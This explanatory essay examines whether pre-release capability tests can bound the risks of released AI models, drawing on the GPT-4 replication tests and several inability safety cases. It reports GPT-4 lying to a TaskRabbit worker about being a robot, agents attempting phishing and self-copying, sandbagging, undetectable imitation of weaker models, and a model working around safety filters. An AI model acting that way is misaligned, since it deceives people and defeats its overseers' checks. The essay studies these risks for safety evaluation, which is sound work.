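# Whether capability tests done before fine-tuning and release can bound the risks of the released AI model

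## Model versions, capability tests and what a bound on risk means

Before releasing their models, AI developers test them for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping a novice make a biological weapon. The results help developers decide whether to release a model and what protections to put around it. But a developer may test one version, then train it further, connect it to new tools, or let customers train it on their own data. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test of OpenAI's GPT-4. Before the model's wider release in 2023, ARC Evals, then the testing team of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, checked whether it could spread on its own. Researchers still disagree about how far a reassuring result from such a test can bound what the released model can do and how much harm it can cause.

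### From pretraining to release and after

A language model turns input into output using a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the process into stages that overlap in practice. Developers first collect and clean data, much of it from the internet. They then pretrain the model on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is the *base model*, which has absorbed a great deal of information but has not been trained to follow instructions or act as an agent.

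*Post-training is* everything the developer does to the model's weights after pretraining. It includes supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on worked examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward can be based on human ratings or on an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more pretraining, but recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use. Testing only the base model therefore misses more capability than it would have a few years ago.

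One example of this path is a model that the developer Anthropic offers under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026), the technical document that accompanies a release, on 1 September 2026. After pretraining, Anthropic trained the model to act as an assistant in line with a written constitution. During training it saved copies of the weights, which are usually called *checkpoints* but which Anthropic calls snapshots. It also made a *helpful-only version* for testing, which follows instructions and lacks the usual training to refuse harmful ones.

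Developers combine a model's weights with other software to make a product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes between a model, such as GPT-5, and a system, such as ChatGPT, which adds a chat interface, content filters and web access. Some of this added software is *scaffolding*, which lets a model use tools and work through a task in many steps. The *final version* is the checkpoint that the developer releases, together with its tools and safeguards. Anthropic's model has two final versions with identical weights. Fable 5.1 is available to everyone and has extra safeguards that block risky requests in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those safeguards for vetted people and organisations.

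Developers keep changing models after release, for example by fine-tuning them again or connecting them to new databases. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists other changes that may call for a new test: web search, a longer context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once), or a service that lets customers fine-tune the model themselves.

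Developers can test a model at any point on this path. Shevlane and colleagues recommend testing weaker models before a big training run, then testing the model itself at regular intervals during the run, before deployment, and after any update that could raise the risk. They add that even internal deployment, where only the developer's staff use the model, could need a test first. Anthropic's practice is roughly similar. It tests several snapshots during training and bases its final judgement on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it.

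Some tests are run on earlier versions of a model because time is short. UK AISI can finish light automated tests in a few days, but its most thorough tests, which involve domain experts and human trials, can take several weeks. Unless the developer delays the release, tests that long have to start on whatever checkpoint exists at the time. For Mythos 5.1, the people who probed the model for help with biological and chemical weapons generally used an earlier helpful-only snapshot, which Anthropic describes as representative. Some automated biology tests ran on the final version.

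Test results from one stage of development are also a poor guide to the model at another stage, whether earlier or later. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, warns that a standard test on an early-stage model might be uninformative before fine-tuning, presumably because the model cannot yet express its knowledge in the form the test requires. Shevlane and colleagues point out that results from the end of development will probably reveal little about the base model, especially if the developer has fine-tuned the final model for safety.

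### What a capability test involves

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes a system's capabilities, which are what it can do, from its propensities, which are what it *tends* to do. The two can vary separately. For example, a model may be able to write malicious software but refuse nearly every request for it. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes new tests for four propensities, including risk aversion and the tendency to answer beyond one's knowledge. It reports that systems with similar capabilities performed differently, in predictable ways, because their propensities differed.

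A capability test is meant to measure what a model can do, regardless of its propensities, and refusals are the obvious obstacle. A model that refuses to discuss viruses will score low on a virology test even if it could answer the questions correctly. For this reason, Anthropic took several of Mythos 5.1's biology scores from the earlier helpful-only snapshot. Even that snapshot refused or underperformed on a small fraction of tasks, though Anthropic does not think this changed its conclusions.

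*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, breaks a capability test into four steps. One of Anthropic's exercises with Mythos 5.1 fits these steps well.

1. **Name the harm.** The testers pick the outcome they want to limit. It can be a number, such as how many hidden security holes a model plants in company code per month. Anthropic's concern here was a model that could replace the scarce experts whom anyone developing a *new* biological or chemical weapon would need.
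2. **Build a *proxy task*.** Testing directly for mass harm would itself be dangerous, so testers use a safe, measurable task that resembles the dangerous one. Anthropic and a partner, Frontier Design Group, gave teams 16 hours to plan how to protect crops against a hypothetical engineered pathogen. Each team paired a PhD-level biologist with a specialist in language models. Two teams had plant pathology specialists, and the other three had general microbiologists.
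3. **Elicit.** *Elicitation* is the work of getting a model to show its full ability. UK AISI's methods include rewording prompts, adjusting settings, fine-tuning on similar tasks, getting round safeguards and building scaffolding. Participants in Anthropic's human-run tests generally had the helpful-only snapshot with extended reasoning, web search and research tools.
4. **Extrapolate.** The testers reason from the proxy task back to the harm.

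The results were hard to extrapolate from. The specialist teams scored only marginally higher, the graders could not reliably tell their plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic accepted that generalists with the model had largely closed the expertise gap on this task. It still judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare weapons expert, because across its wider set of tests the model produced few new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and gave unreliable technical estimates. That may well be right, but Anthropic reached it by judgement rather than calculation. Anthropic also says that some of the weaknesses its testers saw may be more pronounced in the helpful-only version they used. To the extent that is true, the released model is a little stronger than the version on which Anthropic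 based its conclusion.

Proxy tasks can also stop being good indicators of the harm. In one of Anthropic's automated tests, a model has to design DNA fragments that would pass the security checks of companies that make DNA to order. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one of ten pathogens. But the automatic grading may reject some designs that would work and accept some that would not, and Anthropic plans to retire the test.

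A test result means little unless the testers describe what they tested. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, ask testers to identify the exact model version, including whether it is a fine-tuned variant, and to record the settings, the tools, and the limit on computing or number of queries. *Frontier Lag* (2026) says that without the elicitation details, a claim about a model's capabilities is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

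### Lower and upper bounds

Suppose a tester hides a file on a practice computer and asks a model to break in and fetch it. If the model retrieves the file, and no one accidentally left an easy way in, then the model can break into that computer. A single success is enough to set a *lower bound* on the model's ability, meaning that the model is at least this capable.

A model that fails a test may lack the skill, or it may have lacked a tool, run out of time, or needed another try. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists other reasons why a model can fail a single item, such as ambiguous wording or a grading program that misreads the answer, and treats only repeated failure across similar tasks as a sign of weakness. A failed attempt therefore does not establish an *upper bound*, meaning a level that the model's ability does not exceed.

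A little notation helps, if one pretends that ability fits on a single scale. Let *s* be the best score the testers obtained and *c* the model's true ability. The difference between them, *g*, is the elicitation gap:

*c* = *s* + *g*, where *g* is zero or more.

The test measures *s*, which is a lower bound on *c* because *c* cannot be less than *s*. An upper bound needs a separate argument that *g* is small, which the test score does not provide. If the developer then changes the model before release, the released model's ability is *s* + *g* + *d*, where *d* is the ability that later training and tools add. In principle *d* could be negative, but developers usually do this extra work to increase the model's ability. A developer who leaves a safety margin between the test score and the danger level is in effect betting that *g* + *d* will not exceed that margin.

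Anthropic's September results include claims that rest on lower bounds and claims that rest on upper bounds. On a test of virology questions with images, the model scored 0.58 against an average of 0.221 for human experts. This score is a lower bound on the model's ability, and it helps explain why Anthropic treats the model as able to help people with basic training make *known* weapons. The claim that the model cannot stand in for a rare expert on new weapons requires an upper bound, so it depends on how well the testers drew out the model's abilities.

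Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests cannot deliver an upper bound, because there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation has reached its limit. Redwood Research, by contrast, defines a capability evaluation as something that produces an upper bound. Both positions still leave room for an upper bound that holds under stated assumptions. Redwood's bound covers particular models in a particular deployment setting, and much of its essay concerns the assumptions behind it. Barnett and Thiergart allow that tests could in principle assess misuse of an existing model, if the testers are better than any attacker at finding dangerous uses and nobody steals the weights, but they doubt that current tests come close to this. The practical question is whether the assumptions hold for a given test.

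In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) says it is well known that tests can only set a lower bound on a model's capability. He also argues mathematically that a model could imitate a weaker one without leaving any trace in its behaviour, if it can draw every distinction its evaluator can and knows how the evaluator perceives. Behaviour alone therefore cannot prove that a model lacks an ability unless the model cooperates. The proof shows that such an imitation exists, but it does not show that any current model can compute it.

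Mahran also points out that what a bound covers depends on what "the model" means. A sound bound on the bare weights would have to cover a new tool or prompt, because either is just another input. A bound on the deployed system does not automatically apply after a new tool is added, because the tool makes it a different system. A developer who tests with one set of tools has usually bounded something narrower than the weights.

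### From ability to risk

Risk depends on the people and circumstances around a model as well as on the model. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights and so the same underlying ability, but a stranger who wants help with a pathogen faces more obstacles with Fable. The Frontier Model Forum separates the risk before safeguards from the risk that remains after them. Anthropic relies on this distinction for known weapons. It assumes the ability is there and judges the catastrophic risk to be low, but not negligible, because of filters, access controls and protection against theft of the weights. A capability test cannot support that judgment, which needs evidence about the safeguards.

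The group of people using a model can change without any change to its weights. In June 2026, Anthropic gave the less restricted configuration of the previous model only to a small number of trusted partners; its successor went to vetted individuals as well as organisations. Risk also depends on how many outputs a model produces, particularly when the risk comes from the model's propensities. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. At that upper limit, a million outputs would include a hundred such cases.

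A model that cannot complete a harmful task alone may still do the part its user could not. Shevlane and colleagues note that users, other people or other AI systems can supply the capabilities a model lacks. This weakens the argument from inability, which is attractive because the issues above should not matter if a model really cannot do the harmful thing. Some tests therefore measure people and model together, by comparing how novices perform on a simulated task with and without the model's help.

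Tests can also overstate risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which systems often do better in controlled tests than in real work, so a high score does not necessarily mean high risk. According to UK AISI, assessing risk from test results requires detailed modelling of specific paths to harm.

Redwood Research offers a workable way to think about bounding misuse risk, in which a team of testers plays the attackers. The result holds if the team is at least as capable as the people it stands in for. A hundred full-time contractors are probably more capable than the likely pool of lone terrorists. But Redwood doubts that any developer could assemble a team to stand in for the whole machine-learning research community, whose methods for getting more out of a model keep improving after the test is over.

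## The GPT-4 tests of 2023 and the argument behind a negative result

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In between, more than fifty outside experts looked for dangers in the model. ARC Evals, now the independent nonprofit METR, investigated the speculative risk that GPT-4 might copy itself to new computers and gather the money and other resources it needed to keep running without human help.

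ARC Evals started from a threat and designed a test for it. In *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, the team's leader, Beth Barnes, described the plan as finding the most plausible way for a given system to cause an existential catastrophe, then asking why a judgement that the system was safe might be wrong. Self-copying worried the team because it would be hard to predict, control or bound the damage from a model that kept spreading and improving itself.

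### What ARC Evals tested

A language model only produces text, so ARC Evals put GPT-4 inside a simple program that ran the code it wrote. The model could also reason in writing before acting and delegate tasks to copies of itself. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* says ARC Evals wanted to know whether this program, running on a cloud server with a small amount of money and an account with a language-model provider, could make more money, set up copies of itself and become more robust. Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, objected when some people described this as a test of whether GPT-4 could escape human control. He said ARC Evals was testing what an unmonitored model could do if it had already escaped.

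The tasks included:

- running a phishing attack, which tricks someone into giving up login details, against a particular person
- installing an openly available language model on a fresh server
- drawing up a sensible overall plan and spotting the main weaknesses in its own situation
- covering its tracks on the server it was using
- hiring people through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to do simple tasks, some of them physical

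In an example that drew a lot of attention, GPT-4 messaged a TaskRabbit worker to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. ARC Evals had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should hide that it was a robot and make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker sent the solution.

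GPT-4 could do that one step, but it failed at the whole task. OpenAI reported that in preliminary tests the model was "ineffective" at replicating, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. In the same document, OpenAI also wrote that the model was "probably not yet capable" of replicating on its own. The second statement is a claim about the model itself, so it needs assumptions beyond the results of those experiments.

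OpenAI disclosed that ARC Evals could not fine-tune the model and did not have the final version. The final version had a longer context window and, in some cases, stronger problem-solving, and weakness in these areas had limited the earlier versions. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement of the released model would need experiments that "involve the final version of the deployed model" and in which ARC Evals did "its own fine-tuning". It listed both as next steps, so neither had happened when GPT-4 came out.

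The tested and released versions of GPT-4 differed less than they could have, because neither was the base model. OpenAI had already fine-tuned GPT-4-early, the early version it describes in most detail, to follow instructions. GPT-4-launch, the released version, had further training to make it more helpful and less harmful. Expert testers had found the base model hard to use.

Later in 2023 ARC Evals published a fuller study and announced it on the forum LessWrong in *ARC Evals new report*. It built four agents (models combined with scaffolding) from GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, and gave them twelve tasks, ranging from searching for information in a file to fine-tuning an open-source language model. ARC Evals chose the tasks so that an agent would probably have to be able to do almost all of them before it could replicate on its own.

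The agents completed only the easiest tasks and made some progress on the harder ones. In one task, ARC Evals told a GPT-4 agent to get a Harvard student's login details by phishing, with a volunteer as the target. The agent researched someone else with the same name and made an unconvincing login page. It then got stuck clicking the wrong part of a web host's site, so the page never went online.

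ARC Evals concluded that the quality of scaffolding and prompting made a significant difference, and it saw many ways to improve its agents. It also concluded that fine-tuning for unrelated purposes could strengthen the abilities needed for replication, since GPT-4-launch completed three more tasks than GPT-4-early. The team did not think its agents captured everything the models could do, or that its results gave a robust upper bound. It was confident, however, that casual users without access to fine-tuning were highly unlikely to come close to building a self-replicating agent.

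Christiano did not think such tests yet gave convincing evidence about dangerous capabilities, and he thought fine-tuning might be the most important thing they lacked. He preferred to see the work as practice for the institutions that would later do this kind of testing.

### The argument in five premises

To get from a failed test to a bound on the released model's risk, a developer needs an argument along these lines:

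1. The tested version failed the proxy tasks.
2. The test would have shown the dangerous ability if the tested version had it.
3. The developer's later training adds little to that ability.
4. Users, attackers and new tools add little to it either.
5. Without the ability, the harm is unlikely.

If all five hold, the risk of that harm from the released model is bounded.

Premises 1 and 2 together imply that the tested version lacks the ability. Premises 3 and 4 extend this conclusion to the released model as people use it, and premise 5 connects the ability to the harm. In the notation of the previous section, premise 1 is that the score *s* is low, and premise 2 is that the elicitation gap *g* is small. Premises 3 and 4 together mean that *d*, the ability added later, is also small, if *d* includes what other people add after release.

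This is an *inability argument*. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues define it in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) as the claim that a system cannot do something "even absent any safeguards". They contrast it with arguments from control, where safeguards stop the model, and from trustworthiness, where the model could do harm but reliably does not. They consider inability the simplest and best understood of these arguments, and wrote that developers in 2024 largely relied on it, explicitly or not.

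An argument that depends on several premises can be weaker than it looks. Goemans and colleagues suggest attaching a probability to each claim in such an argument. If premises 2 to 5 each have a 90% chance of being true and are independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. A model can be harmless even if the argument for its harmlessness fails, so the other 34% is not the chance of a catastrophe. The premises are also unlikely to be independent. A better fine-tuning method, for example, could undermine premises 2, 3 and 4 at once.

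### How the premises held up for GPT-4

The evidence supports premise 1. GPT-4 failed at replication in pre-release tests, and ARC Evals' agents failed most of the harder tasks later that year.

Premise 2 had much weaker support. Goemans and colleagues describe thorough elicitation as using tools, scaffolding and fine-tuning, with repeated rounds of improvement until further work stops yielding gains. ARC Evals used a simple program and no fine-tuning. Barnett and Thiergart give an example of how much scaffolding alone can matter. On one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo, a later model in the same family, initially exploited only 5% of the software memory flaws of a common type. With new scaffolding, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when given several attempts.

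Barnett and Thiergart also explain why missed abilities matter more in a test like ARC Evals'. To test for misuse, testers only need to be better than human attackers at finding what a model can do. But a model acting on its own, towards goals its developers did not intend, might use abilities that no human tester had found. Self-replication is that kind of risk, so premise 2 has to meet a higher standard for self-replication than for phishing by criminals.

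Premise 3 looks wrong as stated. Three extra tasks out of twelve is not a small gain, especially from training that was not aimed at replication. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) did find that the base and post-trained models performed equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, and OpenAI concluded that the model's exam ability came mainly from pretraining. But an exam question takes one answer, while setting up a server takes a long series of actions in which a single mistake can make the whole attempt fail. Post-training could easily add little to exam performance and a lot to performance on agent tasks. METR later measured its effect on agent tasks directly, starting from the base model.

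A weaker version of premise 3 still holds, and it is enough to bound the risk. The extra training made GPT-4 better at the tasks but did not bring it close to replicating.

Nobody had properly tested premise 4. OpenAI explicitly excluded fine-tuning by customers from the scope of its system card, and ARC Evals' reassurance applied only to casual users who could not fine-tune the model. A reader commenting on *ARC Evals new report* pointed out that OpenAI was due to open GPT-4 to fine-tuning later that year, and asked whether this would make misuse easier and improve the model's scores on dangerous tasks.

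There was already evidence that tools could add a good deal to GPT-4's capabilities in other areas. One of OpenAI's outside testers connected GPT-4 to chemistry tools, including a literature search, a molecule search, a synthesis planner and a tool that checked whether a supplier sold a compound. The tester could then find purchasable alternatives to a given chemical. The tester started from a harmless leukaemia drug, but OpenAI warned that the same method could work for dangerous compounds.

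So of the first four premises, only premise 1 had solid support in 2023, but the conclusion still seems to have been right. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that the newer GPT-4o scored 0% across 100 trials on replication tasks, although it completed some of the individual steps. A few runs passed the automatic grader, but manual checks showed that the model had not really done the task. In one case it had started a web server with the right interface but no language model behind it. These results are decent evidence that the older GPT-4 could not replicate either, though how strong the evidence is depends on how hard OpenAI tried to draw out GPT-4o's abilities.

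GPT-4 was also far from having the abilities that worried ARC Evals. METR measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long a human programmer would need. Understanding AI gives METR's estimates as about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Earning money, renting servers and keeping copies of oneself running would presumably take a person much longer than four minutes. This gap probably did more than the tests to make the conclusion safe, and a developer could not count on it with a model that can complete tasks 180 times as long.

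### Whether the harm requires the ability

Premise 5 depends heavily on which harm the developer has in mind. OpenAI's testers found that GPT-4 could save several hours on some research relevant to weapons without losing accuracy. It could also write realistic phishing messages when given background on the target. A person can do damage with either ability even if the model cannot copy itself. The replication tests could therefore bound only the risk from replication. Christiano described replication as neither necessary nor sufficient even for an AI takeover, the threat behind the tests. He thought it worth testing because it features in some of the simplest takeover stories.

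A more recent inability argument relies more explicitly on premise 5. In 2025, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. To do so, the lab claimed, a model would need basic awareness of its own situation and the ability to act unnoticed as well as the most skilled humans can. The lab's tests suggested that Gemini lacked the necessary abilities.

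Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, looked for severe harms that did not require such stealth and found two good candidates. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone. In 2012, a bad code release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, one bad change that nobody had to hide got through ordinary checks in a place where it could do enormous damage.

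CrowdStrike's case is enough to put the premise in doubt, though the two examples do not settle the matter. Both were accidents, while Google DeepMind's claim is about deliberate harm, and Knight Capital's loss falls short of the $1 billion that the reviewers set as the financial threshold for severe harm. But if a careless company can do as much damage as CrowdStrike did under normal oversight, a model with access to the same systems might not need to be highly skilled at concealing its actions. Google DeepMind had backed its claim with little more than an analogy to human employees, whom ordinary oversight has mostly kept from sabotaging their companies.

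Premise 5 can also fail if nobody has thought of the threat. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a language model also trained on genetic data might notice biological dangers that humans have missed. Goemans and colleagues accept that testers cannot cover completely new kinds of attack. For known attacks, they propose testing the easiest routes to harm, reasoning that a model that cannot help a beginner with a basic attack is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. For new ones, they would rely on monitoring after release and a plan to take the model offline quickly. They admit that harm could occur before the developer responds, and that a developer cannot take back a model whose weights anyone can download.

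### Whether warning signs would come first

Developers do not retest a model after every change, so between tests they rely on seeing *precursor* abilities, easier skills that should appear before the dangerous one. ARC Evals' twelve tasks served roughly this purpose, because an agent starting to pass the harder ones would have been a warning even if it still could not replicate.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers have little basis for relying on this. The gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability may be smaller than expected, so a model could cross it before the next test. The two may also appear together because something else, such as a new training method, produced both. Better elicitation could have the same effect without any new training.

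The assumption is more reasonable when the precursors are parts of the dangerous ability, not just skills that tend to accompany it. An agent that cannot set up a language model on a server will struggle to copy itself to one. But Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model can also learn from what it reads during a task. A model that narrowly fails every part of a job might learn the missing skills while doing it. The GPT-4 results also give a sense of how quickly a model can gain precursor skills. The training between GPT-4-early and GPT-4-launch was enough for three of the twelve tasks, although the developer had not been trying to teach any of them.

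### Stating the assumptions

Writing out the argument behind a negative result would expose these problems, which is much of the case for regulation that Barnett and Thiergart (2024) make in *Declare and Justify*. They want developers to identify and justify the assumptions behind their tests whenever they claim that a model is safe. The assumptions they list include that the developer has considered all the relevant threats, that the proxy tasks are valid, and that the testers drew out the model's abilities well enough. Developers who report only that a model failed a test don't state any of these assumptions.

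Goemans and colleagues share the aim but are more hopeful about the result. Their template lays out an inability argument for cyberattacks as a tree of claims, each with its evidence and the objections to it. One objection is that testers under commercial pressure may choose tasks the model does badly on. Goemans and colleagues accept that some claims could be false, in which case the conclusion would fail. They still expect such imperfect arguments to make developers' reasoning more rigorous and help critics identify exactly where they disagree.

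The outside review of Google DeepMind's argument shows that such reviews can work. Barrett and colleagues did it with six people working about one day a week for three months, with little help from the company. They could do so only because Google DeepMind had published its reasoning and opened up its tests, and they praised it for both. They judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini did not show the dangerous abilities on those particular tasks, but weak support to the more important claim that it lacked them in real use.

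Several of the reviewers' objections apply to the premises above. Google DeepMind had not ruled out *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, and this weakens premise 2. To make its product more useful, the company was also working to improve some of the abilities whose absence it relied on, which is a problem for premise 3. The reviewers could not tell whether "the model" included the tools and memory it would have in use, so premise 4 remains open.

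The reply to Barnett and Thiergart is right that people can check a stated inability argument, and that this is better than leaving the argument unstated. But the argument held up poorly when checked, roughly as Barnett and Thiergart would have predicted. The remaining disagreement is over what a developer should do when an assumption fails. Goemans and colleagues would set the danger thresholds low enough to allow for some error. Barnett and Thiergart also want conservative limits, but do not think tests should be the main basis for safety decisions.

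*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) goes further with Google DeepMind's case. It reworks the case to rely mainly on oversight and other safeguards, and finds strong reasons to drop the inability part. Many of the objections it lists would defeat an inability argument that stood alone. For example, both claims about missing abilities depend on the same kind of proxy test, and tools, memory or accumulated context might let the model act unnoticed even if it could not when tested. These objections matter less when the case relies mainly on safeguards. Capability tests would still be useful to a developer who took this advice because, as Barnett and Thiergart put it, they can show the latest point at which someone has to act.

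## What zero successes in a limited test can show

GPT-4o failed all 100 of its trials on OpenAI's replication tasks, but it might still have succeeded on another trial. Statisticians have long known how to calculate an upper limit on the success rate from a run of failures. The calculation is simplest when the model performs as well as it can, its tools work, the grader makes no mistakes, and the developer releases exactly the model it tested. Real tests rarely meet all these conditions, so the resulting limits are a best case.

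### The upper limit after a run of failures

Suppose a model has the same chance *p* of succeeding on every attempt, and no attempt affects another. Its chance of failing *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the success rate at which *n* straight failures would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If the true rate were higher than this, the tester would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no successes at all.

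The limit is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. Medical researchers call this approximation the rule of three and use it for side effects that never appeared in a drug trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces it in the medical literature back to 1975. The approximation works well above about 30 attempts. With 10 attempts, it gives 30%, while the exact limit is 26%.

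If GPT-4o's 100 failed trials were independent, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is about 3%. For 300 such failures, the limit is about 1%. A model with a 1% success rate would succeed about 10,000 times in a million similar uses, so a model that failed all 300 attempts in testing could still succeed that often after release. The true number could also be lower, even zero. Lowering the limit to one success in a million uses would take about three million failed attempts, which is impractical when each attempt takes an agent hours.

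The 5% is only a convention. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a version of the formula that works for any confidence level. Using 99% confidence instead of 95% raises the limit after 300 failed attempts from 1% to about 1.5%. The number of attempts usually affects the limit much more than the confidence level does.

### Repeated attempts at the same tasks

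Three hundred attempts might mean 30 attempts at each of 10 tasks. If the model either can or cannot do a given task, the first attempt shows which, and the other 29 add no information. The tester then has only 10 independent results, so the upper limit on the share of such tasks the model can do is 26%, not 1%.

Most real tests fall somewhere in between. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) attributes the uncertainty in a test score to luck in the model's answers and luck in the choice of questions. Asking every question several times reduces the first source of uncertainty but not the second. In one worked example, where the model's chance of a correct answer varies evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, repetition can remove at most two-thirds of the variance. The tester needs additional questions to reduce the rest.

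Related questions cause a similar problem. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct error bars were three times as wide as those calculated by treating the questions as independent, so the test was about as precise as one with a ninth as many independent questions.

This is harder to fix when a test has no successes. The usual formula for the error bar on a pass rate gives zero when the pass rate is zero, so the tester needs the exact limit. Because every attempt failed, the tester also cannot estimate from the results how strongly the attempts were related, and has to use knowledge of the tasks to decide how many of the 300 failures to count as separate evidence.

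*New Report*, a 2026 summary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes a related distinction between *benchmark accuracy* (performance on a fixed set of questions) and *generalized accuracy* (performance on the wider universe of similar questions). Estimates of generalized accuracy need wider error bars. Safety claims are nearly always about something like generalized accuracy, because the concern is what the model could do to servers other than the ten practice ones in the test.

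Even generalized accuracy covers only questions similar to those in the test. The statistics are valid if the tester drew the tasks at random from all the tasks of interest, but testers usually write or choose dangerous tasks by hand. Ten failed attempts to break into ten different servers are some evidence of how the model would do against similar servers, but they set no upper bound on how well it can write a phishing message.

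### How likely a capable model was to pass

The upper limit depends only on the number of failures, but some failures are more informative than others. A model that fails an easy hacking test is probably bad at hacking, while one that fails a test most expert hackers would also fail might still be good at it.

Bayes' theorem puts numbers on this. Let *q* be the probability, before the test, that the model has the dangerous ability, and let *m* be the *miss rate*, the chance that a capable model fails the test anyway. If incapable models always fail, the probability that a model is capable after it fails is

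*qm* / (*qm* + 1 − *q*).

*Bayesian Analysis of Target Detection with Enhanced Receiver Operating Characteristic* (2019) applies the same reasoning to a sensor that has not detected a target, and adds a term for false alarms.

Suppose 20 of 100 models are capable, so *q* is 20%. If capable models fail the test half the time, 10 capable models and all 80 incapable ones fail. A model that fails therefore has a 10 in 90 chance of being capable, or about 11%. If capable models fail only 5% of the time, one capable model fails along with the 80 incapable ones, and the chance is 1 in 81, or about 1%.

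| Probability of being capable before the test | After failing, if capable models fail half the time | After failing, if capable models fail 5% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 11% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 33% | 4.8% |
| 80% | 67% | 17% |

A failed test is much less reassuring if the model was likely to have the ability to begin with. That probability was presumably low for GPT-4 and replication, but it rises as models improve. If a developer already thinks a model is 80% likely to have an ability, there is still a 17% chance that the model has it after failing a good test.

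Suppose a model counts as "capable" if it succeeds on at least 1% of attempts. A model that succeeds exactly 1% of the time has a 0.99³⁰⁰ chance of failing all 300 independent attempts, which is about 5%. Under that definition, a test of 300 attempts has a miss rate of at most about 5%.

However, extra attempts only reduce the chance that a capable model fails every time through bad luck. Suppose there is also a 30% chance that the test setup lacks a tool the model needs to succeed. The miss rate rises to about 33%, and a model initially judged 20% likely to be capable is still about 8% likely to be capable after 300 failures. Unlimited attempts would lower that only to 7%. Sandbagging would have the same effect, because a model that is deliberately failing will fail every time.

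In drug safety, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads that a trial found no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they studied, and for how long. AI developers often report the number of attempts but seldom estimate how often their tests miss a capability the model has.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, build a theoretical model of how often tests miss dangerous capabilities. They place abilities on a single scale of danger and assign the tests a sensitivity at each level. If an AI model has passed a danger threshold, the chance that the tests miss this is e^(−*A*), where *A* is the total sensitivity of the tests between the threshold and the AI model's true level. A miss rate of 5% requires an *A* of about 3.

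A test is therefore most likely to miss a model that has only just crossed the threshold, because the tests have hardly any range in which to catch it. This is a problem for developers who want the earliest possible warning. Bova and colleagues also accept that measuring the sensitivity of real tests will usually be difficult, so their formula is more useful for comparing testing plans than for calculating a particular model's risk.

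### Forecasting rare behaviour at deployment scale

A popular model answers billions of queries a day, while a typical safety test has hundreds or thousands. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a small test can miss. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, received 313 harmful requests. It gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them on a single try, but to 74% at least once when each request was repeated 10,000 times.

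Some of that increase could come from mistakes by the automatic judge. If it wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000, it would flag about 63% of requests by mistake. But the same judge flagged only 17.9% of requests for another model, Olmo-3-7B, so errors are probably not the main explanation.

These results mostly concern propensity, since the model already knew much of what it was refusing to say. They still matter for the risk from a released model, and they suggest a way to learn more from a failed attempt. A model that refuses a request 99.9% of the time and one that refuses it 99.9999% of the time will usually look identical in a test with one try per request, but the difference becomes important when there are very many requests.

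Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this difference to predict failures that have not happened yet. Their method has four steps:

1. Write a set of test queries and measure each one's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model responds with the harmful behaviour. In most experiments they calculated the model's probability of producing one particular harmful sentence, which is much cheaper than sampling thousands of answers.
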